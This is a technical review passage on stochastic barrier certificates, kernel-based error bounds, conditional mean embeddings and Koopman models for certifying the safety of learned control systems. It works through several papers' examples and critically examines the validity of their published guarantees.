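A barrier certificate assigns a number V(x) to every state, low where the system starts and high where it must not go. If V grows slowly enough on average, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state within T steps. An abstraction instead records where the system can go from each cell. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) call barriers and abstractions the two most common ways to bound a safety probability from below, since it usually cannot be computed exactly, even for linear systems with noise.

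Let the state follow x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + v(t), where f already includes the controller and v(t) is independent noise. A stochastic barrier function satisfies four conditions:

V(x) ≥ 0 for every x,

V(x) ≤ eta for every initial x,

V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe x,

E[V(f(x) + v)] ≤ V(x) + c for every safe x.

Here c is the largest expected growth per step, not the share of B² that had this symbol in the error bounds. The four conditions imply that

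P(the system stays safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (eta + cT).

To prove this, freeze the state as soon as it becomes unsafe and consider

W(t) = V(x(t)) + c(T − t).

While the system is safe, V grows by at most c per step in expectation and the second term falls by c. Once the state is frozen, only the second term changes. W therefore never grows in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale, like the gambler's wealth in the proof of the uniform error bounds. W starts at eta + cT or less and ends at 1 or more if the system has become unsafe. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity is at least 1 is no greater than its mean, so the probability of becoming unsafe is at most eta + cT.

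A low guarantee may reflect a poor choice of V. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t), where the noise v(t) is normal with standard deviation 0.1, and the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.1 and must keep |x| below 1. For V(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01. The expected increase in V is largest at x = 0, which gives c = 0.01, and the largest initial value of V gives eta = 0.01. The guarantee for ten steps is then 0.89. With V(x) = x⁴, eta is 0.0001, c is 0.00036 and the guarantee rises to 0.996. The actual risk is practically zero, because x would have to move more than eight standard deviations from its mean to leave the safe set.

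### Adding the error bound

If f is unknown, the engineer cannot compute the expectation, but an error bound confines f(x) to a box around mu(x). Reed and colleagues require the growth condition for every point z in that box:

E[V(z + v)] ≤ V(x) + c whenever |zᵢ − muᵢ(x)| ≤ epsilonᵢ(x) for every component i.

The search for V is now a robust optimisation that minimises eta + cT under the worst-case z at every state. If the error bound holds at all safe states, f(x) is always among the values of z considered, so the certificate applies to the real system. Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into regions and use the largest error bound in each.

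Suppose the learned model in the example is mu(x) = 0.5x, with the same error bound everywhere. The table gives the guarantee for ten steps.

| Error bound epsilon | V(x) = x² | V(x) = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0.996 |
| 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.475 |

In the worst case, the error pushes the state outwards at every step, so even a moderate error bound can leave no guarantee.

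### Piecewise constant barriers

Engineers often take V to be a polynomial and find its coefficients by sum-of-squares programming, a convex method that proves a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This works badly when there are obstacles inside the safe set, because a polynomial that rises to 1 at a small obstacle tends to be high around it as well. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, divide the safe set into K cells and give V a constant value bᵢ on each. Outside the safe set, V is 1. The growth condition then needs no integrals of V:

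Σⱼ bⱼ pᵢⱼ + pᵢᵤ ≤ bᵢ + c.

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from cell i to cell j, and pᵢᵤ is the probability of moving from cell i to an unsafe state. The condition must hold for all probabilities within the intervals that an abstraction would use.

Suppose the system starts in cell 1 and at each step moves to cell 2 with probability at most 0.02, otherwise staying in cell 1. From cell 2 it becomes unsafe with probability at most 0.1 and otherwise returns to cell 1. Setting the barrier values to b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 treats cell 2 as unsafe and gives c = 0.02, so the probability of staying safe for ten steps is at least 0.80. The best value, b₂ = 0.098, reduces c to 0.00196 and raises this lower bound to 0.980.

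With many cells, the difficulty is that the unknown values bⱼ multiply the unknown probabilities pᵢⱼ. Mazouz and colleagues offer three algorithms:

- The first replaces the worst case over probabilities with its dual, a minimisation that fits into one large linear program. The result is exact, but the program has about 2K² variables.
- The second alternates between two smaller problems. It finds the best barrier for a finite list of probability distributions, then looks for a distribution that violates the growth condition and adds it to the list. It stops at an exact optimum after finitely many rounds, but the list can take up a lot of memory.
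- The third minimises eta + cT by gradient descent. This works because the worst-case value is a convex function of the numbers bᵢ. It uses the least memory, although it may stop before reaching the optimum.

The tests all used systems with known equations and covered ten steps. For a two-dimensional linear system with two small obstacles and 2,926 cells, all three algorithms gave a guarantee of 0.927, after 3,162, 98 and 21 seconds. Computing the transition intervals took another 48 seconds. A polynomial barrier of degree 30 guaranteed only 0.075. A neural network barrier reached 0.928 but took an hour. With only 900 cells, the neural barrier guaranteed 0.792, compared with 0.494 for the method being tested.

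For a six-dimensional quadrotor model with obstacles, gradient descent on 46,656 cells took 2.7 hours to certify a safety probability of at least 0.900. This guarantee covers ten time steps of 0.01 seconds, or a tenth of a second. For an eight-dimensional model, 128,000 cells and almost eleven hours gave a lower bound of 0.560, while simulations suggested a safety probability of about 0.95. Even 128,000 cells allow only about four divisions per axis in eight dimensions, because the number of cells in a piecewise barrier grows exponentially with dimension, as it does in abstractions.

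They also cannot give a better guarantee than an abstraction with the same cells and intervals. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that a barrier bounds from above the unsafe probability that dynamic programming computes at each stage. For piecewise barriers, the argument takes a few lines. Let Uₖ(i) be the worst-case probability of becoming unsafe within k steps from cell i. It is zero for k = 0, so it is then at most bᵢ. If Uₖ(j) ≤ bⱼ + ck for every cell j, then

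Uₖ₊₁(i) = max over p of [Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Uₖ(j) + pᵢᵤ] ≤ bᵢ + c(k + 1).

The backward calculation of the previous section computes Uₖ directly. In the two-cell example it gives 0.982 instead of 0.980, and it needs only one pass over the cells for each time step. The advantages of a barrier are that the same function covers every time step and that anyone with the intervals can check it in a single pass. A polynomial barrier may also need no grid.

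### Certifying a pendulum and a linear system

Reed and colleagues computed piecewise barriers with the dual linear program for two simulated systems. The first was an inverted pendulum with a controller taken from a public leaderboard. The pendulum's angle had to stay within 0.5 radians of upright and its angular velocity within 1.1 radians per second. They used 1,600 cells, and the pendulum started in the four central ones. The second was a four-dimensional linear system that contracts towards the origin. For this they used 2,401 cells, and the system started in the central one.

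Both models used deep kernels. The pendulum model used 50,000 readings to train its networks and 600 for the regression, while the linear system's model used 20,000 and 200. The noise was bounded by 0.1 degrees and 0.1 degrees per second for the pendulum, and by 0.05 in every component for the linear system.

Eta was 0.000001 in every case. The table lists the published one-step probabilities and times, along with ten-step values calculated as 1 − (eta + 10c).

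| System | Error bound | c | One step | Ten steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Reed, probabilistic | 0.000001 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 136 s |
| Pendulum | Reed, deterministic | 0.077 | 0.923 | 0.23 | 147 s |
| Pendulum | Hashimoto | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 | 2,979 s |
| 4D linear | Reed, probabilistic | 0.000001 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 451 s |
| 4D linear | Reed, deterministic | 0.172 | 0.827 | 0 | 2,880 s |
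| 4D linear | Hashimoto | 0.249 | 0.749 | 0 | 13,233 s |

A loss of 7.7 percentage points per step reduces the guarantee to 23% after ten steps and to zero after thirteen. For the linear system, the guarantee from the deterministic certificates reaches zero after five steps with Reed's bound and four with Hashimoto's. These figures apply to the published one-step barriers. Optimising a barrier for T = 10 could reduce c by allowing a larger eta. With the bounds of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Abbasi-Yadkori, the guarantee was zero after three steps for both systems.

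For the deterministic error bounds, c need not be an actual probability of leaving the safe set. Suppose the shortest unsafe path that the widened images permit takes m steps. If the worst case follows this path with certainty, V must rise from at most eta to at least 1 in m steps, by at most c per step, so eta + mc ≥ 1. The best barrier for a one-step horizon then has eta = 0 and c = 1/m. For m = 2, it guarantees only a 0.5 probability of staying safe for one step, although the system cannot leave the safe set in one step.

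This would explain most of the deterministic results. Setting m to 2, 4 and 13 gives c = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.077, close to three of the four published figures. It would also explain why the pendulum's two values of 0.499 do not add up to 1, since both could be one half with the later digits cut off. If this is the cause, the backward calculation with Reed's deterministic bound would have certified the pendulum for twelve steps with certainty, whereas the barrier guarantees only 8%.

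The pendulum comparison also puts Hashimoto's bound at a disadvantage. Reed and colleagues had to set lambda above w² to keep the calculations stable, which meant using a larger noise limit than the real one in Hashimoto's bound.

### What the 95% confidence covers

Reed and colleagues assign 95% confidence (delta = 0.05) to the certificates from their probabilistic bound, but their theorem gives this confidence only for one component of f at one state chosen in advance. The guaranteed probability that all components are within their bounds at such a state is only 90% for the pendulum model, which has two components, and 80% for the linear system, which has four. The barrier proof requires the growth condition to hold at every safe state. Taking the largest error bound in each cell does not meet this requirement, because the probability is still guaranteed only for each state separately,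 not for all states together.

Considering only a single run doesn't help much. A run of ten states with two components each involves twenty error bounds, and if each bound has a failure probability of 0.05, these probabilities add up to 1. The true confidence may be high, but the theorem does not establish 95%, or any positive confidence, for the whole certificate.

The uniform bound from a grid would fix this for independent data like these. To cover a million grid points and both components of the pendulum with a total failure probability of 0.05, the multiplier of the noise term must rise from 2.72 to 6.03, with a small correction for the gaps between grid points. The deterministic term, which comes from missing data, stays the same. It is still larger than the new noise term where a prediction spreads its weight evenly over more than about 36 readings. Finding out how much of the 0.999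 remains would require recomputing the barrier with the wider bounds.

Another possible repair is to use the Lipschitz-based uniform bound for functions drawn from a Gaussian process, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also describes.

The bound from a grid would still depend on B. Reed and colleagues used B = 2 for both pendulum components and values from 0.9 to 1.5 for the linear system. They estimated these norms with Hashimoto's method, increased the estimates, and checked the resulting bounds in simulation. However, no finite B is valid for the linear system with a squared exponential kernel, as in their two-dimensional linear example. They also do not prove that their values hold for the deep kernels. The lack of a proven B affects the deterministic certificates too.

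### Choosing the control inputs

An engineer can also use a barrier to find safe inputs. Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates*, divide the inputs into small sets and compute the largest expected growth of V for each cell and input set. If the required safety probability is p, every input in a set is permissible in that cell when this growth is at most (1 − eta − p)/T. For p = 0.95, eta = 0.01 and T = 10, the limit is 0.004. The algorithm removes the worst input sets and recomputes the barrier until the guarantee reaches p. In their simulations, more data enlarged the set of permissible strategies, which gives a robot more freedom to collect further data safely.

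Their method includes the chance of a model error in the transition probabilities, as Jackson and colleagues' abstractions do, so the guarantee again shrinks with every step. If the intervals allow a probability delta of becoming unsafe from every cell, the guarantee over T steps cannot exceed 1 − delta T. The printed formula for the upper limits mistakenly adds up the cases in which a cell's image misses the target, instead of those in which the two overlap.

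Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, were, to their knowledge, the first to combine control barrier functions and Gaussian process models to design a safe controller for an unknown system. Their system runs in continuous time without random disturbances, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with f unknown and g known. V must be at most 0 on initial states and positive on unsafe ones. At every state there must be an input u for which V does not increase, whatever the model error d within its bounds:

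∇V(x) · (mu(x) + d + g(x)u) ≤ 0.

If the error bound holds, the system stays safe forever, because V can never rise from zero or below to a positive value. The guarantee does not weaken with each step, and its only probabilistic part is the confidence in the error bound. To find V, a solver proposes coefficients for a polynomial, searches for a state that violates the conditions, and adds any such state to the list for the next attempt.

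Jagtap and colleagues applied this to a simulated jet engine model with two state variables, nine possible inputs and 35 readings. Using an error bound of 0.05 for each component, they found a quadratic barrier and reported a safety probability of at least 0.9839. They considered the norms and information gains too hard to compute, so they used a million random simulations, rather than an RKHS theorem, to estimate the probability that the error bound holds. They argue that f satisfies the RKHS assumption because it is continuous, but its components are polynomials, which have no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel they use.

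The published barrier also violates the condition on V. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.323, which is one of the initial states, V does not change with x₂, and the input acts only on x₂. There, x₁ increases at a rate of 0.323, so V rises at about 500 units per unit of time, whatever the controller does. The theorem therefore does not apply to this barrier as printed. V is about −4,456 at that state, so a weaker condition that applies only where V reaches zero might still hold. The paper's simulated trajectories stayed safe.

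*Formal Synthesis of Safety Controllers for Unknown Stochastic Control Systems* (Wajid, Awan and Zamani, 2022) extends the approach to systems with both random disturbances and measurement noise. The method computes controllers together with lower bounds on the safety probability, and the paper demonstrates it on controlling room temperature and keeping a vehicle in its lane.

### Certificates without a norm bound

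Some methods construct a barrier without bounding the error of a learned function in an RKHS. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) construct one directly from observed transitions. They draw random states, observe several next states from each, and replace the expectation of V with an average plus a safety margin. They look for a polynomial that satisfies the barrier conditions at all the sampled states. With enough samples, the polynomial is a valid barrier at every state, with a frequentist confidence chosen in advance.

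This scenario method needs neither a kernel nor the distribution of the noise. But samples alone cannot rule out a violation between them, so the method needs a limit on how quickly the barrier conditions can change from one state to the next. A Lipschitz constant provides this limit, and the engineer has to justify it just as they would B. The samples must also come close to every state, and the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. The engineer must also be able to restart the system many times from each randomly chosen state. This is easy in a simulator but difficult on a physical machine, and some of those states may be dangerous.

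Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, need only one recorded trajectory and no measurements of the full state. They assume polynomial dynamics with finitely many unknown parameters, choose a prior distribution for them, and sample parameter values from the posterior distribution given the data. They use some of these samples to build a barrier by sum-of-squares programming and the rest to test it. If 1,000 independent test samples all satisfy the barrier conditions, with 99% confidence the barrier fails for at most 0.46% of the posterior distribution.

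The guarantee requires the real parameters to be drawn from the chosen prior, and the model can't represent a friction term that isn't polynomial. The proof also assumes independent samples, but the sampling algorithm produces correlated ones, so Lefringhausen and colleagues discard most of them to reduce the correlation. *LUCID* (2025) and other methods that embed the transition distribution in an RKHS make different assumptions, which the next section covers.

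An engineer can keep testing a certificate while the system runs by measuring how much V grows at each transition. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) develops a monitor for barriers and controllers learned from data, where the growth condition may fail at states the training data did not cover. The monitor accumulates statistical evidence against the condition from the observed transitions, so the engineer can stop relying on the certificate. It can detect a violation only after the system has reached states where the condition fails.

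## Bounds on learned transition distributions and Koopman models

The growth condition of a barrier certificate V depends on f only through E[V(x⁺)], the expected value of V at the next state x⁺ given the current state x. An engineer can learn this expectation directly from recorded transitions, without a separate model of the noise.

This matters when noise does more than slightly perturb the next state. Suppose a drone approaches an obstacle at 0 and passes it on the left or the right with equal probability, so that its next state is −1 or +1. Let V(x) = exp(−x²/2), which is high near the obstacle. Regression on the next states converges to their average, 0, where V is 1, but the expected value of V at the next state is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607.

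### Conditional mean embeddings

The distribution of the next state can itself be a point in an RKHS. Place a kernel bump at every possible next state and average the bumps according to their probabilities:

m(x) = E[k(·, x⁺)].

This function is the conditional mean embedding. The reproducing property gives E[V(x⁺)] = ⟨V, m(x)⟩ for every V in the RKHS. For the drone, m(x) is the sum of two bumps, centered at −1 and +1 and each scaled by 1/2, and its inner product with V is 0.607.

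From n transitions (xᵢ, xᵢ⁺), the estimate is

E[V(x⁺)] ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ(x) V(xᵢ⁺), with a(x) = (K + n lambda I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The weights are those of Gaussian process regression, with n lambda in place of lambda. Here they multiply the values of V at the next states instead of the next states themselves.

If the engineer fixes V in advance, the earlier error bounds apply. Each V(xᵢ⁺) is a noisy reading of the function g(x) = E[V(x⁺)], and if V stays between 0 and 1, the noise is sub-Gaussian with R = 1/2. The engineer then needs a norm bound for g. A program that searches for V needs more, because the error bound has to hold for every candidate at once. With m̂(x) for the estimated embedding, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

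|E[V(x⁺)] − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) V(xᵢ⁺)| ≤ ‖V‖ ‖m(x) − m̂(x)‖.

The engineer can compute ‖V‖, since V is the engineer's own choice. The distance between the true and estimated embeddings remains unknown.

### The ambiguity set and its radius

An ambiguity set is a ball around the estimate that should contain the true embedding. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure distance in an RKHS whose members assign an embedding to each state. If the true m lies within radius r of m̂, the error at x is at most r ‖V‖ √k(x, x). It is therefore enough to check the stricter growth condition

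Σᵢ aᵢ(x) V(xᵢ⁺) − V(x) ≤ c − r ‖V‖ √k(x, x).

For the radius they use

r = √(C/n) (1 + √(2 ln(1/delta))),

where C is an upper limit on k(x, x).

This formula is for an easier problem, in which all n samples come from one distribution and each has weight 1/n. The weights of a conditional embedding are unequal and depend on x, and Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi (2020) explain in *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* that this complicates the use of standard results. The formula also does not depend on where the data lie. At a state x many length scales from every sample, the weights are almost zero, and so is m̂(x). With k(x, x) = 1 and little noise, the true m(x) has a length of nearly 1, so a ball centred on m̂(x) with a radius much below 1 cannot contain it. For n = 2,000 and delta = 0.00001, the formula gives a radius of only 0.13.

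The true embedding may not belong to the larger RKHS. For example, if the next state has the same distribution from every current state, then E[V(x⁺)] is constant in x, and a nonzero constant has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. Majumdar and colleagues note that this kernel meets the technical conditions of the embedding theory, such as bounded moments. Those conditions ensure that m(x) exists at each state, but not that m has a finite norm as a function of x.

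Even a correct radius of this size would rule out guarantees over long horizons. If k(x, x) = 1, then ‖V‖ is at least 1, because V has to reach 1 at unsafe states. V cannot fall on average from the state where it is lowest, so an accurate estimate of its growth there is about zero or more. Under the stricter condition, c must then be at least about r, and the guarantee 1 − (eta + cT) falls to zero after roughly 1/r steps, or about eight steps for r = 0.13.

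### From samples to a certificate with LUCID

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues built *LUCID*, a program that turns recorded transitions into a barrier certificate. It treats the whole system, including any neural network controller, as a black box. The user supplies independent transitions from random states, the initial and unsafe sets, and the horizon T.

LUCID first computes the weights a(x) with a squared exponential kernel. It then looks for a barrier in the form of a short Fourier series:

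V(x) = α₀ + Σⱼ [αⱼ cos(ωⱼᵀx) + βⱼ sin(ωⱼᵀx)],

after rescaling the state. The frequencies ωⱼ are fixed, so V depends linearly on its coefficients. LUCID approximates the expected next value of V in the same basis, with a matrix that maps the coefficients of V to those of its expectation. Every barrier condition is now linear in the coefficients.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states. A series without high frequencies cannot change sharply between closely spaced points, so LUCID checks the conditions on a lattice and tightens each one by a computed amount to cover the states in between. The result is a linear program that minimises eta + cT. Its margins account for the states between lattice points and for the ambiguity set, but it has no separate margin for the error from approximating the expectation with a few frequencies, so the ambiguity set's radius would have to cover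 that error too.

All four benchmarks used 1,000 transitions:

| System | Steps | Lattice points | Run time | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 dimension | 15 | 300 | 1 s | 93.07% |
| Nonlinear, 2 dimensions | 5 | 108,900 | 4 min 38 s | 63.17% |
| Nonlinear, 2 dimensions | 5 | 108,900 | 3 min 20 s | 51.63% |
| Overtaking car, 3 dimensions | 5 | 343,000 | 93 min 56 s | 53.66% |

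A neural network steers the car in the last example. Simulations from selected initial states gave safety probabilities of about 95% to 100%, so the certificates are conservative relative to the fitted model. The number of lattice points also grows exponentially with the dimension.

The LUCID paper states that its barriers are correct for the real system if the user chooses an appropriate radius. Without a radius, the proof applies only to the learned model. The paper says that the certificates for the two nonlinear two-dimensional systems hold only for "the empirical distribution", meaning the embedding estimated from the data, and none of the printed benchmark settings includes a radius.

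The linear example shows how much a radius would weaken the guarantee. It uses the system from the first barrier example, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t), but |x| now starts at no more than 0.5 and must stay below 0.9. LUCID's settings limit the norm of V to 2, and it found a barrier with eta = 0.006 and c = 0.004. With n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the formula of Majumdar and colleagues gives r = 0.109. This would add 2r = 0.218 to c and reduce the guaranteed probability of safety to 11% after four steps and to zero after five. But it would take a disturbance of 6.5 standard deviations to push the state from |x| = 0.5 out of the safe set in one step.

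For each of the first three systems, the published probability is also the highest of those listed for different kernel and frequency settings. These range from 44.69% to 63.17% for the first nonlinear system. An engineer who picks the best of several certificates should divide the failure probability among them, as with several values of lambda.

### Learning a controller and a barrier together

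Majumdar and colleagues apply the same embedding while a reinforcement learning algorithm is still training its controller. Their method, kernel-based safe exploration (KBSE), labels recorded states as safe or unsafe and fits V to the labels as a weighted sum of bumps. It recomputes V regularly from up to 2,000 transitions. KBSE changes the controller's action only after the system has entered an unsafe state. It then fits a linear model to 500 recent transitions and chooses the closest action that should bring V back below its unsafe level.

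They compared KBSE with four common safe-learning algorithms that penalise violations during training. The cost in the table measures violations per test episode.

| Task | State variables | Violations in training | Published safety probability | KBSE test cost | Lowest cost of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 | 0 |
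| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker | 17 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Ant | 27 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 | 0 |

KBSE did best on the larger simulated robots. For the four-legged ant, it earned a reward of 5,820, against 1,404 for the best competitor, and had no violations in test episodes. On the two smallest tasks it was no safer than the alternatives. The zero cost for the mountain car came from controllers that earned no reward. KBSE also did not prevent violations during training, when the ant had 105,113 in 600,000 steps.

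These results support KBSE as a learning method, but the published safety probabilities are not valid guarantees. These probabilities cover whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and KBSE used a radius of r = (1 + √10)/√n, or 0.093 for n = 2,000. By the argument above, such a radius leaves no guarantee after about eleven steps. Even by this formula, a horizon of 1,000 steps would require more than 17 million transitions. The discrepancy may come from the printed rule for c, which takes the smallest value over all states. It should take the largest, because the growth condition has to hold at every state.

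Majumdar and colleagues also misstate the confidence. They report delta = 0.00001, for which 2 ln(1/delta) is 23, but they use 10, which comes from taking the logarithm in base 10. By their theorem, the radius corresponds to delta = 0.0067. The theorem also requires independent transitions, and drawing them at random from the stored data does not make them independent, because the controller produced them in sequence while it was learning.

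### Safety probabilities by backward recursion

Thorpe and colleagues use the embedding to estimate the safety probability itself. Let Vₜ(x) be the probability that a system in state x at time t stays in the safe set until time T and is then in a target set. V_T is 1 in the target set and 0 elsewhere. At earlier times, Vₜ(x) is E[Vₜ₊₁(x⁺)] if x is safe and 0 otherwise. Replacing each expectation with Σᵢ aᵢ(x) Vₜ₊₁(xᵢ⁺) turns the calculation into matrix products. The method needs no grid, and for a fixed controller the weights aᵢ(x) are the same at every step. The main computation is inverting one n-by-n matrix, although a high-dimensional system may need many more transitions.

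Their error bound depends on the state. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, it simplifies to

2‖a(x)‖ + (3/lambda) √( ln(2/delta) / (2n) )

for one time step, with probability at least 1 − delta/2, and the total error is at most T times as large. The intention is to give tighter bounds where data are plentiful. But ‖a(x)‖ tends to zero far from the data, so this bound is smallest where the engineer knows least.

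The proof leaves out the error caused by smoothing. Suppose 10,000 transitions all start from one state, where the true expectation is 0.9, and set lambda = 1. The weights add up to 1/2, so the estimate is about 0.45. The bound for delta = 0.05 is 0.05, but the actual error is about 0.45. A small lambda reduces this error but increases the second term of the bound, which exceeds 1 for n = 10,000 when lambda is below 0.04. The proof also treats an operator on the RKHS as a single number.

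The functions Vₜ also do not fit the theorem's assumption that each lies in the RKHS with norm at most 1. V_T jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target set, but a continuous kernel's RKHS contains only continuous functions. With k(x, x) = 1, a function of norm 1 can equal 1 at only one state x, because it must then be the kernel function k(x, ·) centred there. A barrier avoids this problem because the engineer can choose a smooth V and compute its norm.

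### Koopman models

In the 1930s, B. O. Koopman proposed following functions of the state instead of the state itself. Such a function ψ is called an observable. For the pendulum, it could be the height of the weight. The Koopman operator 𝒦 turns ψ into the function that gives its value one step later:

(𝒦ψ)(x) = ψ(f(x)).

This operator is linear in ψ even when f is nonlinear. For example, if x(t+1) = x(t)² and x is positive, the observable ln x doubles at each step. For a system with random disturbances, *Koopman for stochastic dynamics* (Hertel, Philipp and colleagues, 2025) defines (𝒦ψ)(x) as E[ψ(x⁺)], which a conditional mean embedding also provides.

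Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) approximates the Koopman operator with a matrix. The engineer chooses a finite list of observables and fits the matrix that best predicts their next values from their present ones. The result depends heavily on this list. Kernel EDMD uses kernel functions centred at the data points as the observables, so the engineer only has to choose the kernel. To predict any other observable ψ, it interpolates ψ from its values at the data points, evaluates the interpolant at the measured next states, and interpolates those results.

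Earlier guarantees mostly limited only an average error over states. Köhne, Philipp and colleagues (2024), in *L∞-error bounds for approximations of the Koopman operator*, proved the first uniform bounds for kernel EDMD. Let S stand for interpolation at the data points, so that the approximation is S𝒦S, and split the error into two:

𝒦ψ − S𝒦Sψ = 𝒦(ψ − Sψ) + (𝒦Sψ − S𝒦Sψ).

With exact data, the noise-free error bound applies to both terms. If P_max is the largest value of the power function, ψ − Sψ is at most P_max ‖ψ‖ everywhere, and looking at it one step later does not change that. The other term is the interpolation error of the function 𝒦Sψ, whose norm is at most ‖𝒦‖ ‖ψ‖, where ‖𝒦‖ is the largest factor by which 𝒦 can increase an RKHS norm. Together they give

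|ψ(f(x)) − (S𝒦Sψ)(x)| ≤ (1 + ‖𝒦‖) P_max ‖ψ‖ for every x,

which is the result in the form that Hertel and colleagues state, for a system that stays in the sampled region.

### Why the RKHS must be invariant

The proof requires 𝒦ψ to lie in the RKHS whenever ψ does, since otherwise ‖𝒦‖ is infinite. Köhne and colleagues cite a theorem that under Gaussian (squared exponential) kernels, this invariance can hold only for affine dynamics (a linear map plus a constant). For example, it fails for the dynamics f(x) = sin x. If ψ is a bump, then ψ(sin x) is periodic, and a periodic function has no finite norm under this kernel.

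Köhne and colleagues therefore use Wendland kernels, which are piecewise polynomials that vanish beyond a fixed distance. Functions in the resulting RKHS need only a limited number of derivatives. If f is smooth enough and invertible, and stretches and compresses the state space only by bounded factors, then ψ(f(x)) has as many derivatives as ψ by the chain rule. The RKHS is then invariant and ‖𝒦‖ is finite.

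The engineer still needs a value for ‖𝒦‖, which takes the place of B. The overview *Koopman operator theory* (2026) refers to an explicit estimate for certain smoothness spaces. But ‖𝒦‖ depends on the unknown f, and exact readings at finitely many states cannot bound either ‖𝒦‖ or the norm of f.

The constant matters more for predictions over many steps. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026) notes that ‖𝒦‖ typically exceeds 1 in an RKHS. If ‖𝒦‖ is 1.2 and a bound multiplies by it at every step, the factor after 20 steps is about 38. The norm of the 20-step operator may be much smaller than 1.2²⁰, so the paper recommends a bound based on the multi-step operators in such cases.

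Random disturbances add another error, because the engineer no longer observes E[ψ(x⁺)] exactly. Hertel and colleagues replace these expectations with averages over sampled transitions. Their error bound has a deterministic part that shrinks as the data points get closer together and a probabilistic part that shrinks as the number of samples grows. *Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations* (Olguín, Osses and Ramírez, 2025) derives a probabilistic bound that decreases like 1/√n and extends to average trajectories. Such bounds can be very loose in practice. *Error bounds for kernel-based approximations of the Koopman operator* (2023) reports that its bounds on the prediction error were "far too conservative" for a simple system.

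### From an error bound to a stable controller

Robotics engineers often plan with Koopman models whose accuracy nobody has quantified, and *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) points out that such controllers come with no guarantee for the real system. Strässer, Schaller and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based error bounds of bilinear Koopman surrogate models for nonlinear data-driven control*, derive an error bound designed to fill this gap. They consider systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u with an equilibrium at x = 0. Let Ψ(x) be the vector of kernel bumps at the data points, shifted so that Ψ(0) = 0. For a single input u, their model is

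Ψ(x⁺) = AΨ(x) + b u + u DΨ(x) + e(x, u),

with matrices A and D and a vector b computed from data. Without the error e, the model is bilinear: it is linear in Ψ(x) for a fixed u and linear in u for a fixed state.

The theorem bounds e by a sum of terms that all vanish at x = 0 and u = 0. On a bounded region this simplifies to

‖e(x, u)‖ ≤ c₁‖x‖ + c₂‖u‖.

Because this error bound shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, a controller can bring the system all the way there, whereas a constant bound would only show that the system gets close. Existing robust control methods can be used to search for a controller that stabilises the bilinear model for every e within the bound. If one exists and the bound is correct, it also stabilises the real system, with no probability of failure. But stability alone does not ensure that the system avoids obstacles on its way to equilibrium.

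To collect the data, the engineer must start the system at each chosen state several times, with different inputs, and measure the results exactly. For the pendulum, a 20-by-20 grid requires at least 800 experiments and produces a model with 400 observables. The sampling interval must also shrink fast enough as the grid gets finer. Strässer and colleagues suggest that recorded trajectories, grouped into clusters, might eventually replace the repeated starts.

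For the least smooth kernel the paper allows, with two continuous derivatives, the interpolation error falls like h^1.5, where h is again the fill distance of the data points. Halving the error takes 2.5 times as many data points in two dimensions and 256 times as many in twelve. The paper says that the constant in front depends only on the region, but it must also depend on the dynamics, because two systems that agree at the data points but differ between them produce the same model and can have different errors. In the bound of Köhne and colleagues, ‖𝒦‖ accounts for this dependence.

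In a simulated room-temperature example with one state variable, Strässer and colleagues built a model from five data points and designed a controller for c₁ = c₂ = 0.05. The controller brought the temperature to its target from all 100 random starting values, faster on average than controllers from two other Koopman models. The simulations show that the design method works, but Strässer and colleagues assumed 0.05 instead of computing it from their theorem, so the stability guarantee depends on an error limit that they did not establish for this system.

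### Comparison with learning f

The three approaches need different knowledge and different experiments:

| | Learning f | Conditional mean embedding | Kernel EDMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | distribution needed to compute E[V(x⁺)] | any distribution, which may vary with the state | none in the deterministic bounds |
| Sensor noise in the next state | allowed, within a known limit or sub-Gaussian | assumed absent | assumed absent |
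| Unknown constant | norm of f | norm of the embedding m | norm of the operator 𝒦 |
| Data | one trajectory can be enough for some bounds | independent transitions | points throughout the region |

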